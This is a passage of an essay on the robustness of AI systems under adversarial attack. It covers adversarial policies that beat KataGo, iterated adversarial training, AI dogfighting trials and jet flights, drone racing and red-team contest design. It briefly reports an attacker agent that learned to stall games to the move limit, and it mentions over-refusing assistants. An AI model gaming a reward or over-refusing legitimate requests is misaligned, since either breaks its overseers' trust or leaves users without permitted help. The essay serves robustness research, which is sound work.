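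The researchers' estimates of training compute imply that this update took only about 290 V100 days. KataGo had received roughly 15,600 V100 days of training between its May 2023 and May 2024 networks. Nearly all of that went into ordinary Go rather than the repair. Still, someone who already had a working attack could catch up with a year of KataGo's development using about 2 per cent as much computing.

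### The gift attack

The researchers also tested whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings. They started another attacker from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to target rings, and trained it for about 1,700 V100 GPU-days against the December 2023 network. This training produced what they call the gift attack.

*Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the trick. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two of its stones for nothing. KataGo seems able to capture one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which Go's superko rule forbids to prevent endless games. The attacker then plays the key move itself and brings a group of its dead stones back to life.

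KataGo's network had trained under this rule, and its input marks which moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would have been pointless, because KataGo gained nothing from the exchange.

In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*, Wu suggests that the network has overgeneralized. The same shape comes up fairly often in normal games, where the stones are usually played in a different order and the superko rule doesn't matter. When he changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, so it evidently hadn't learned that the rule could decide the game.

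The gift attack does worse than the cyclic ones when KataGo has many visits because the disaster is only two or three moves away, so a search can find it fairly easily. Pelrine used the attack to beat the December 2023 network at one visit, where the network has no real search, but *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the method is difficult for humans to learn and requires more precision as visits increase.

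During training, this attacker learned to drag out games until they reached the move limit. This slowed training, and the researchers worried that the attacker could win games it would have lost if play had continued. They began counting such games as losses, and later increased the penalty until the attacker stopped. Between those two changes, the training schedule raised KataGo's search from 128 to 256 visits too early. The attacker's win rate collapsed and recovered only after the researchers returned to 128. If they had given up over either problem, they might have reported that KataGo had no such weakness.

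### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A developer who trains only on known attacks has to wait for somebody to find the next one. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training an attacker and training a defence against it. They started with the original KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary.

In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving. It played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the new KataGo until it won most of its games at a chosen number of visits or used up its budget.

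After nine rounds, the final network lost only a few per cent of its games against the eight attackers from earlier rounds. But the ninth attacker, which trained against this final network, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. It still used a ring, this time with a very small group inside. People find these rings subtly different and no harder to deal with, but KataGo's training on one kind carried over poorly to the next.

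A network can look more robust than it is if the attacker trained to beat it is weak. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did relatively badly against the networks they were trained to beat, but the ninth attacker beat all of those networks, even when they used a lot of search. The researchers concluded that the weaker attackers had got stuck during training, and that the networks they faced were no safer than the final one.

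The ninth attacker built on eight earlier rounds, but a real attacker might have only the finished program. The researchers therefore also trained a new attacker, starting from the early version of the original adversary that had produced the gift attack. It found another cyclic attack, which leaves many stones exposed to capture on the next move. KataGo's ring often includes bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones separated by a gap. These are normally well connected because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the player can respond in the other.

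The fresh attacker won 81 per cent of games when the repaired KataGo had 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096, and more training no longer helped. A third attacker, trained from the finished version of the original adversary, won 91 per cent at 512 visits and also failed at high visit counts. So the repair gave real protection to users who run KataGo with plenty of search, at least against attackers with budgets like these. The ninth attacker had used about five times as much computing as the fresh one, including the computing it inherited, which might explain much of its success at 4,096 visits.

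The repair made KataGo somewhat worse at normal Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original network beat the repaired one in 66 per cent of games, a gap of about 115 Elo points. That's a small loss for a superhuman program, but it would bother people who want the best analysis of ordinary games.

### Changing the network

If the weakness comes from KataGo's kind of network, more training data may never fully remove it. According to Wu's double-counting theory, the weakness comes from the way KataGo's convolutional network passes information from point to point. In a vision transformer, every part of the board can exchange information with every other part in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with this kind of network to see whether it had the same weakness.

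The program was strong but much weaker than KataGo. With 32,768 visits it won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just short of superhuman at that setting. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, still won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

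Training the attacker took 4.7 times as much computing as training its victim, mostly because that total includes the training of the original adversary, from which the attacker was developed. The additional training alone took less computing than the victim's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a transformer can have the same weakness, but not that the weakness is easy to find from scratch. It also doesn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The researchers now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play rather than the network's architecture.

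Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got better results by mixing the two designs. Their network alternates convolutional layers, which are good at local patterns, with transformer layers, which can process the whole board. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the cyclic adversary's attacks succeeded 24 per cent of the time against this network, compared with 70 per cent against a purely convolutional network of similar depth. The mixed network also won more of its ordinary games.

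That's encouraging, but the 24 games came from an adversary trained against KataGo. They show that the mixed network handles existing attacks better, but so did the repaired versions of KataGo. An attacker trained against the mixed network could well succeed more than 24 per cent of the time.

### Reasons for hope

These results include some good news for defenders, because stopping any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. If researchers could find attacks with less computing, a defender could run hundreds of rounds instead of nine, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.

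The repairs also seem to have reduced the number of ways to beat KataGo. The original adversary won 97 per cent of games against the unrepaired version at 4,096 visits, and no later attacker in the table did as well at that setting. The cyclic attacker that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had stopped most other shapes from working.

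The new attacks that work against a lot of search took more computing to find than the original attack on an undefended KataGo. Tseng and colleagues say this of the new attacks in general, but the fresh attacker learned to beat the nine-round network at 256 visits sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended one.

A defender could also keep training the program during the attack, much as Libratus did between days of its poker match. A program that changed every night might be much harder to attack than the fixed victims in these experiments. But this only works if the owner can see the attacks. Someone who downloads a copy can practise against it in private, and will have an advantage until the owner learns about the weakness and updates the program.

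I think more training is most worthwhile for developers who need to stop casual attackers. A weakness that only a well-funded team can find is a much smaller problem than one a hobbyist can exploit. Whether more training could remove the weakness completely depends on how many versions of it exist.

### Why more examples may not be enough

Wu thinks there are far too many. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, he lists some of the ways in which fights over a ring can differ:

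- The ring may have a big eye, a small eye or none.
- The stones in it may be solidly or loosely connected.
- The group inside may be dead, alive or undecided.
- The ring may be racing to capture an outside group, trying to make eyes, or both.
- There may be another ring inside the first.

Those five features alone allow up to 108 combinations, not counting the size of the ring, the number of liberties each group has, or special cases such as repeated captures. An attacker needs to find only one combination that the network gets wrong. Wu expects each attacker to settle on one or two more or less by chance, so he doesn't conclude much from which ones it finds.

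Ordinary fights in Go are just as varied, but self-play produces a great many of them, and what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. Wu gives an example involving eyes in his interview with Go Magic. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't help a group survive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But a group that loops back on itself can live with two eyes that look false by this test, because its stones also connect the other way round the loop. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon.

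People are often confused by it at first but pick it up after a few examples. Wu says a network seems to need examples of nearly every variation. He considers the problem unsolved as a research question.

His experience with other rare positions suggests that extra training can help a lot and still leave weaknesses. An 18th-century Go problem, number 120 in the collection *Igo Hatsuyōron*, contains a huge group that one side could capture at once but mustn't capture too early. Normal versions of KataGo are hopeless at it. After about a week of training on that position alone, KataGo found promising moves that Wu hadn't seen in earlier analyses. He also spent months training a network for the small nine-by-nine board, including on many positions it had misjudged. That network improved a lot but still gave questionable evaluations in many lines.

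Wu also has to weigh robustness against other uses of KataGo's training. Volunteers donate the computing, and he says he can often do only one training run, which makes it hard to compare alternatives. He maintains the program in his spare time, usually for an hour or two a week. Most users want accurate analysis of normal games, where rings hardly matter. Tseng and colleagues say they were more willing than Wu to give up some ordinary strength for robustness, and their network did lose some. Wu's choice seems right to me for a free program that people use to study Go, but it would be harder to defend for a system that people had a reason to attack.

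### KataGo's networks in 2026

KataGo has since changed to transformers. According to KataGo's training website, the first official release to support them came out on 29 July 2026, eight days after Shin Jin-seo won his match. The first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August, and the highest-rated network on the site is now a transformer. The developers describe transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and think fixing some training problems will improve them further.

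Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against these networks. The networks may well handle rings better than the old ones did, since they are much stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked. But that transformer and every KataGo network the team tested were vulnerable, so it would be unwise to assume that the weakness is gone.

The ratings don't help settle this. KataGo's developers calculate them from games between KataGo networks, using a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, and warn that the numbers may be a little inflated because no other programs take part. The opponents don't include a cyclic attacker, so a network could gain hundreds of points while its resistance to the attack improved, worsened or stayed the same.

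Testers should also report the exact name of the network and the number of visits, because a failed attack on one version is weak evidence about the next. In 2024, the gift attacker's win rate varied a great deal between KataGo networks of the same design. The attacker may have been specialised to the network it trained against, since Wu found that older networks misjudged the same kind of position.

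### Training against many opponents

If self-play is to blame, a program might do better by training against a varied population. The best-known example is the league that DeepMind used for the version of AlphaStar that reached Grandmaster rank in 2019. It contained three kinds of agent:

- Main agents, which DeepMind wanted to make as strong as possible, played against one another and against saved versions of every agent in the league. They met the opponents that gave them trouble more often.
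- Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, and didn't have to be good against anyone else.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

A main exploiter does the same job as the adversary that beat KataGo, but the main agents then train against it and against saved copies of earlier exploiters. This makes them less likely to lose an old defence while learning a new one. DeepMind also restarted the main exploiters from networks trained to imitate human players, which encouraged them to try new strategies instead of refining one.

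But a league can only repair the weaknesses its exploiters find. The cyclic adversary took so long to learn to beat KataGo's search that an exploiter restarted too early would have missed the attack. AlphaStar's results on the anonymous ladder don't show whether its exploiters found enough. In Ding's Street Fighter II experiments, league training greatly improved ordinary results but hardly changed the worst case.

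Czempin and Gleave got more positive results in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). They suspected that earlier adversarial training had failed because the victim met too few kinds of attacker. In two simple games, they trained victims against populations of opponents, then trained new attackers against those victims. The attackers needed more training to succeed than they did against victims from ordinary self-play, and larger populations gave more protection. This is the right kind of test because the attackers were new. But the games were far simpler than Go, and attacks became harder but were still possible.

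Researchers can vary the environment as well as the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method for two-player games that chooses the two together, on the view that they interact. For example, a driver might handle an aggressive car on a wide road, and a narrow road when it is empty, but not an aggressive car on a narrow road.

Tseng and colleagues suggest two other methods that might discover the cyclic attack during training and remove it. One, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeatedly trains a best response to a mixture of existing strategies and adds it to the population. The other is the equilibrium-seeking method behind DeepNash, the Stratego program. They didn't test either on Go. The best evidence of robustness in any of these games is still the exact calculation for Cepheus in two-player limit poker.

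## Judge a win in a simulator: the air combat trials

Go is the same game in training and in a match, but a program that learns to fly in a simulator will later have to handle air, sensors and aircraft that the simulator only approximates. Anyone relying on its win has to ask how much of its skill depends on the simulator, as well as how an opponent might exploit the program. Both questions apply to the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, and the work that followed has put AI in control of real fighter jets.

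### The tournament

DARPA organised the trials as a first step in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to develop air combat AI that pilots would trust. Eight teams, from a four-person firm to the large defence contractor Lockheed Martin, spent less than a year teaching programs to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range battle between fighter jets. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation and ran the event.

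In the first two rounds, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams fought agents that the laboratory had written. The simplest flew straight and level, and the best had learned by self-play. Many entrants could barely fly at first. The finals ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. The teams met the laboratory's agents on the first day and one another on the second, and the top four played a knockout on the third. Heron Systems won its semi-final 17–2 and beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills (93 per cent) and 16 losses for Heron against other programs.

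Heron's agent, Falco, then faced an Air National Guard pilot with the call sign Banger. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He flew from a chair with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. Falco won all five fights in about ten minutes, and Banger never hit it.

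A 5–0 score alone is compatible with a win rate as low as 48 per cent. The fights were so one-sided that Falco was almost certainly much better than that under these conditions, but the score was a poor measure of how good it was. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0. The two programs therefore had identical scores against humans, although Falco had just beaten Lockheed's agent 16–4.

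### How the agents learned

Pope and colleagues built Lockheed's agent. The simulator rewarded an agent only for damaging its opponent, which a beginner almost never manages, so they added rewards for useful habits such as pointing at the opponent and staying above the minimum altitude. They used different combinations of rewards to train three policies:

- The first tried to get behind the opponent and stay there, in a position the opponent could do nothing about.
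- An aggressive shooter went for the most damaging shots, at close range, even if this left it exposed.
- A conservative shooter valued a shot equally at any distance and tried harder to avoid fire from far away.

A fourth network chose between the three policies ten times a second, and the chosen policy moved the stick, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. Each policy took up to a month to train, and the network that chose between them took up to another week. The agent started against easy scripted opponents and later fought earlier versions of itself and imitations of rival teams' agents. It fought more often against the ones it struggled to beat.

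Heron relied even more on variety. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the finals, explains that Falco trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the plane. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, said the league gave it "the robustness" to beat any opponent it met. Falco's record supports his claim for the opponents it faced in the tournament, but none of them had trained specifically to beat its final version. Attackers used that kind of training to beat Ding's league-trained agents.

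Lockheed's own tests show how much a result can depend on the opponent. Pope and colleagues had 13 versions of their agent fight the two shooter policies 100 times each. Versions 10 and 11b did equally well against the aggressive shooter, each winning 36 more fights than it lost. Against the conservative shooter, version 10 won 12 more fights than it lost, and version 11b won 43 more than it lost.

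Lockheed entered version 9b, which had the best combined results. It lost 26 of its 100 fights against the conservative shooter, one of its own three components. Some of those losses were probably unavoidable, since the agent started about a third of the fights at a disadvantage. Still, losing that often shows that the agent was not close to unbeatable, even though it beat a highly trained pilot 5–0.

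### Why flying straight at the enemy worked

The simulated F-16 had no real gun. Instead, it damaged anything inside a narrow cone extending from its nose, two degrees wide and reaching from 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage depended only on distance:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

Here d is the distance to the target in feet. A target at 1,000 feet takes damage at a rate of 0.8, four times the rate at 2,500 feet. The direction the target is facing does not affect the rate.

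When two aircraft fly straight at each other under this rule, both take damage, and the one that aims more steadily wins. Falco's aim was extremely steady, and Bell said it gained its advantage over Lockheed's agent in the fractions of a second when the other plane's nose drifted off target. Heron had also designed Falco to fly smoothly, adjusting its controls about ten times a second instead of 50.

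Lockheed's agent landed 7 per cent more shots than Falco in the final, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet it tended to break off and prepare for the next pass, which it often didn't survive to make. Pope and colleagues suspect that their training method caused this. They had made the aircraft ten times as hard to destroy in training, to give the shooters more practice at firing and dodging. In such long fights, it can make sense to give up a shot for a better position. Lockheed's agent also could not see its opponent's remaining health, so it sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent go.

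The result of the final therefore depended partly on how well each team's training shortcuts suited the scoring formula. Pope and colleagues report that their agent usually gained the better position whenever it survived the first exchange. The 16–4 score might have been much closer with a different formula or a less reliable gun.

Human pilots rarely attack head-on. Air Force training rules forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and restrict the angle from which a pilot may shoot. Falco sometimes came within 100 feet. At that distance, a pilot who destroys the enemy may fly into the wreckage. Banger said years of following the rules had made him reluctant to take such positions, and that the AI exploited this.

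Falco also had less to lose. Bell told Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* that the agent will take a 51 per cent chance of a kill as the aircraft meet. That makes sense in a tournament, where winning slightly more than half of the exchanges is enough. But if the other 49 per cent meant being shot down, an aircraft that took five such chances would survive all of them only about 3 per cent of the time.

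However, the tactic might still be useful outside a simulator. Bell said Heron could make the agent more cautious, and that a manoeuvre can be frightening and still effective. Banger said he would love to have an uncrewed aircraft take that kind of shot for him in a real war. An air force might reasonably accept risks with a drone that it would not accept with a pilot. It is less clear whether a real drone could aim as well as Falco did.

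### What the simulator supplied and left out

Several features of the simulation affected the result:

- The agents received the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor error. Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that perceiving what the adversary is doing is the hardest part of a dogfight.
- Banger had to get his information from a headset. The organisers tried to give him what the agents had, including a marker pointing towards an opponent who was out of view. But pilots don't usually train in virtual reality, as GTRI, the research institute behind one of the losing entries, points out.
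- Both aircraft used JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator with an unclassified model of the F-16. Pope and colleagues consider it very accurate, but the agents trained and competed on the same model, so the trials could not show what would happen if it was wrong.
- The only weapon was the simulated gun, which needed no trigger. There were no missiles.
- Each fight involved two aircraft and no wider mission.
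- The safety rules for training flights did not apply.
- Nobody felt the forces of a tight turn. This helped Banger, who made several turns at nine times the force of gravity in the last fight. In a real jet, they would have exhausted him.

The exact information probably mattered most, because Falco won through its aim, which depended on knowing precisely where the target was. DeMay and colleagues, who helped run the event, call this "perfect state information" unrealistic.

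Lockheed's team also found that changing the hardware an agent ran on could sometimes change who won a fight. On a different type of graphics processor, the same agent's outputs changed by about one part in a million. The agent made 50 decisions a second and each one affected the next, so the aircraft's path drifted. The team solved the problem by rounding the networks' inputs and outputs.

These changes show that the result of one fight could depend on differences far smaller than any real sensor's error. They went both ways, so they aren't evidence that the agent was worse on the other processor. But a real aircraft would differ from the simulator much more than the two processors differed from each other, and those differences could consistently favour one side.

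### The pilot's fifth attempt

Banger had watched Falco's earlier fights and began with standard tactics. After losing four fights, he said that "the kind of standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working" and that he would try something different, according to Verdict.

In the fifth fight he turned hard away from Falco to avoid its first attacks, then took the fight down towards 1,000 feet. Any aircraft that went below that altitude lost immediately. This was a clever choice because in earlier rounds Heron's agents had broken the altitude limit in almost half of the situations where they were defending. But Heron had worked on this problem before the finals, and Falco stayed above the limit and won again.

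The agents could not learn during the event, so Banger faced a fixed opponent and could look for a weakness. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he survived longer in each fight, but DeMay and colleagues write that he got past the first few passes only in the last one. Either way, he was adapting, but he had only ten minutes, while the team that won ten games in a row against OpenAI Five had days to work out its strategy.

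His failure is decent evidence that Heron had fixed one known weakness, but only weak evidence that it had no others, since he got just one attempt at a new approach. DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try to beat the agents, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). A few months of those attempts would have been a far better test than the televised match, but DARPA's later announcements about ACE give no results from Nellis.

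### Trust as the aim

DARPA wanted the trials to win over pilots, not to prove that Falco was robust. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, says that the goal was "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot". He wanted pilots to let a machine do the flying so that they could concentrate on directing the battle. He said he would consider the event a success if it had convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making smart decisions.

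By that standard the trials succeeded, since Banger said afterwards that he could not honestly claim to distrust the AI's aim. But a demonstration can increase trust without justifying it. A pilot who watches five quick victories sees that the agent is impressive but learns little about the conditions in which it would fail.

Critics called the match overhyped, and many pointed out that a gun duel between two planes resembles Second World War combat more than modern air combat. DARPA's staff mostly agreed that the result had limits. Javorsek told Fortune (2020) that it came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. Tim Grayson, who ran the responsible office, said DARPA had chosen dogfighting because it is a closed problem that an AI can learn well. David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, was bolder, saying as he opened the finals that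 the tools were now ready for weapons designers to use.

People in the programme also meant different things by trust. For Bell, it came from succeeding at a mission in all the ways the developers had tested. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School during later flights, defined it as achieving the aims of a dogfight while following the established norms of safe flying. Falco met Bell's standard in 2020 but would have failed Valpiani's, because it routinely broke the rule against passing too close. Neither standard requires anyone to look for an opponent that could make the agent fail.

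### From the simulator to an F-16

An ACE agent first flew a real fighter in December 2022. The aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software could control it. Four organisations supplied agents, including Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021. In these flights, the X-62A fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons while a safety pilot sat in the cockpit.

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but mentions "some differences" from the simulated results, without describing the differences. DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage, saving a year or more.

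In September 2023 an AI flew the X-62A in combat tests against an F-16 flown by a person. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls them the first such tests in the air. An officer from the test pilot school explains in The Washington Times (2024) that the AI began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking, and finally flew nose to nose with its opponent. The two aircraft often came within 2,000 feet of each other.

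Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, said the agents "performed well", but he and his colleagues withheld the ratio of wins to losses for national security reasons, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). He said the main purpose of the flights was to show that the Air Force could test such agents safely. Without the results, the flights provide no evidence on whether AI can beat a human pilot in the air.

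The X-62A flights are better evidence about safety. Two pilots sat in the aircraft ready to take over, and Hefron said they never had to, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. However, the team made only 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, so the true rate of takeovers could still be as high as 13 per cent of flights.

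That calculation is also valid only if the same system flew every time. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Engineers sometimes loaded a new version while the aircraft waited to take off, and the crew could switch between versions in the air. This is an excellent way to develop software quickly, but it leaves the reliability of any single version uncertain, as with Deep Blue.

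The developers also had to teach the agents to respect limits that the simulation had ignored. Hefron said that the early simulations, in which the AI consistently beat human pilots, had no rules on "how not to break the airplane". The same magazine had reported in 2020 that Falco stayed within the F-16's limits on turning force, so he may have meant other kinds of structural stress. An agent that has to obey such limits has fewer manoeuvres to choose from, so simulated victories won without them may overstate how well it would do in a real aircraft.

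*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. The flight showed that the Air Force trusted the safety arrangements, but it added almost no evidence about how the agent would handle an enemy.

### Flights in 2025 and 2026

Modern fighters usually try to shoot each other down with missiles from far beyond visual range. On 28 May 2025 a Swedish Gripen E flew for the first time with Centaur, an agent developed by the German company Helsing for this kind of combat. Centaur had learned by self-play. It controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres and told the human pilot when to fire, according to Helsing (2025).

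On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a real Gripen D. ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) reports that the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and switched off data from the command-and-control system, to assess Centaur's robustness. Switching off the data was a useful test of how Centaur performs with less information, but it did not test robustness against an adversary, because the team decided in advance what to remove and the opponent was not trying to find the most damaging loss.

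Neither Saab nor Helsing published a score. Ground News' *Saab, Helsing Let Gripen Fighter Fly with AI in Charge* (2025), a digest of press coverage, quotes Saab's Marcus Wandt as saying that the winner varied between the AI and the piloted plane. If the quotation is accurate, the contest was closer than the 5–0 result in the simulator, though the two contests used different aircraft, weapons and agents.

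American tests in 2026 began to remove one of AlphaDogfight's most unrealistic features, the agents' perfect information about their opponents. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents flying the X-62A located their targets with an infrared sensor and made 27 intercepts in eight flights. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) adds that the aircraft guided itself into position against a real T-38 training jet. Getting into position with imperfect information is necessary in a dogfight, but it is much easier than beating an opponent who is trying to degrade that information and shoot you down.

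DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown a standard F-16 converted for autonomous flight, with a person supervising. By September, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA's next step was combat at longer distances, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

Saab has also tested its own agents on the Gripen E for about two years, and a company executive said in October 2026 that they were ready for operational use. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) lists battle damage assessment and area assessment among their tasks, so "ready" doesn't necessarily mean ready to win a fight.

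Saab's new computing centre can run a billion simulations of a one-hour test flight in the time its older machines needed for 1,200. The extra practice should produce much stronger agents, but it won't correct mistakes in the simulator, and it gives agents more opportunity to learn tricks that depend on those mistakes.

### Moving a policy into the real world

Engineers call the move from a simulator to a physical machine sim-to-real transfer. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes problems even in moving agents from the simulator where they learned to one used for training pilots, because the two may represent the aircraft, its observations and its controls differently.

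One remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) argues that an agent keeps more of what it has learned when the simulator accurately reproduces the aircraft and its equipment. Another remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's details during training so that the agent can't rely on any one version of them. Pope and colleagues planned to add this, along with incomplete and uncertain information, before putting their agent in a real aircraft.

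Drone racing offers clearer evidence than air combat because the researchers publish their scores. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports races between an autonomous drone called Swift and three human champions. The drones flew three laps through seven gates on an indoor track. The human pilots steered using video from their drones' cameras. Unlike Falco, Swift had to estimate its position, which it did with an onboard camera and motion sensor.

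The researchers trained Swift's policy in a simulator, then flew the real drone briefly and measured how its position estimates and movements differed from the simulated ones. They added these differences to the simulator and continued training there. This corrects errors specific to one drone on one track and takes much less real flying than learning from scratch.

| Opponent | Races Swift won | Races Swift lost |
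|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 6 | 3 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human. With so few races, its true win rate against these pilots could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 79 per cent. But the result shows that a policy trained in a simulator can compete with champions in the physical world. AlphaDogfight can't show this because its contests took place in a simulator.

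Swift's ten losses show more about its robustness. It collided with its opponent in four, hit a gate in four others, and was slower in only two. Swift could not detect whether it was ahead or behind, so it flew as fast as it could even when a slower, safer lap would have won. The human pilots were trying to win, and nobody tested how Swift would handle a pilot who tried to make it crash.

All the races took place on the track Swift had trained for, where the pilots had a week to practise. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift's vision system can fail if the lighting changes, because it relies on the surroundings looking as they did during training. They suggest training it in more varied conditions. The human pilots coped with such changes. They could also crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked, whereas Swift had not been trained to recover. Swift's policy would also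 need new training for a new track, while a good human pilot can learn one in a few practice laps.

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former Drone Racing League champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It flew with a single forward-facing camera on a course the organisers had built, so the result depended less on a laboratory's own arrangements. But in a knockout each pilot races the drone very few times and has little opportunity to find its weaknesses.

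Sony AI's Ace also moved from a simulator to a real table, so transfer can succeed even for fast physical tasks. All these systems had to cope with real sensors and physics, but their developers could measure those in advance and train for them. An intelligent opponent is harder to prepare for because it can choose tactics the training left out.

### Has anyone tried to break an air combat agent?

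The direct test would be to freeze a finished agent and train an opponent solely to beat it, as researchers did with KataGo. DeMay and colleagues don't describe such a test of Falco, and DARPA doesn't mention one in its announcements about the X-62A flights.

Among the teams with published accounts, Lockheed's came closest to a systematic search for its agent's weaknesses. It tracked results against each training opponent separately and used them to find gaps. When one opponent kept driving the agent below the minimum altitude, for example, the team knew it needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics. This method was sensible, but the opponents were trying to win fights in general or to imitate other teams, and the agent kept changing in response. It's unclear how well the final version would have done against an opponent trained only to beat it.

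Someone may have tried to attack these agents without reporting it. DARPA will not release even the score of its dogfights, and an air force that knew how to make its own agent fail would have good reason to keep the method secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell an agent that has survived a determined attack from one that has never been attacked.

University researchers could test similar agents by attacking them in JSBSim, which is free to use. If the attacks succeeded easily, this would be a reason to worry about agents with similar training, including military ones, but it would not prove that the same attacks work in the air. The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues studied fell over because they could see their opponent's exact posture, and an attack that depends on such fine detail might fail when real sensors are noisy. Real sensors can also be attacked directly, since an opponent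 can hide from them or feed them false signals, which was impossible in a simulator that gave both sides accurate information.

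## Design a contest that tests robustness

Most of the famous matches could not have measured a system's worst case because nobody had both the means and a reason to look for it. An organiser can give participants both. The contest's result will still depend on who takes part, but it can support a much more specific claim about robustness than a 5–0 win does.

### Choosing the terms

The organiser should freeze the system before the contest and publish its exact version and settings. For a commercial product, this means freezing the whole product, because filters around a model may stop attacks that would work on the model alone. If the owner repairs something midway, the organiser should score the repaired system separately. Otherwise the score will combine results from different systems, as Deep Blue's did.

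Attackers need to practise in private, ideally on a copy of the system or, failing that, with a large allowance of queries. If the system is a closely guarded service, its owner can reasonably expect that real attackers will never have a copy, and the organiser can limit access to match, as long as the published claim includes the limit. But owners can be wrong about who will get hold of their system, so it is safer to give contestants more access than the owner expects real attackers to have.

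Prizes should reward finding repeatable failures in the AI rather than winning matches. An attack that works in one game out of ten will rarely win a three-game match, but an attack that worked as often against a system that flies an aircraft would be a serious discovery.

The organiser also has to check that the system still does its normal job, since an assistant that refuses every request can never be tricked into fulfilling a harmful one. In 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest whose prize rules, set out in its *Agent Red Teaming*, reserved $10,000 for people who found requests that the AI wrongly refused.

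The contest should last for months. The program that beat KataGo did poorly when KataGo used a lot of search until late in the program's training, so a short contest would have missed the weakness. It is harder to decide whether contestants should share their findings. Sharing lets people build on each other's work, but separate discoveries help the organiser estimate how many weaknesses remain. If ten teams working alone all find the same weakness, there may be few others as easy to find, but if they find ten different ones, many more probably remain. The organiser could get both benefits by keeping findings private for the first half of the contest and sharing them in the second.

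Trained attack programs and people should both take part, because they are good at different things. A program discovered the ring attack on KataGo, but Pelrine was much better at adapting it to Leela Zero.

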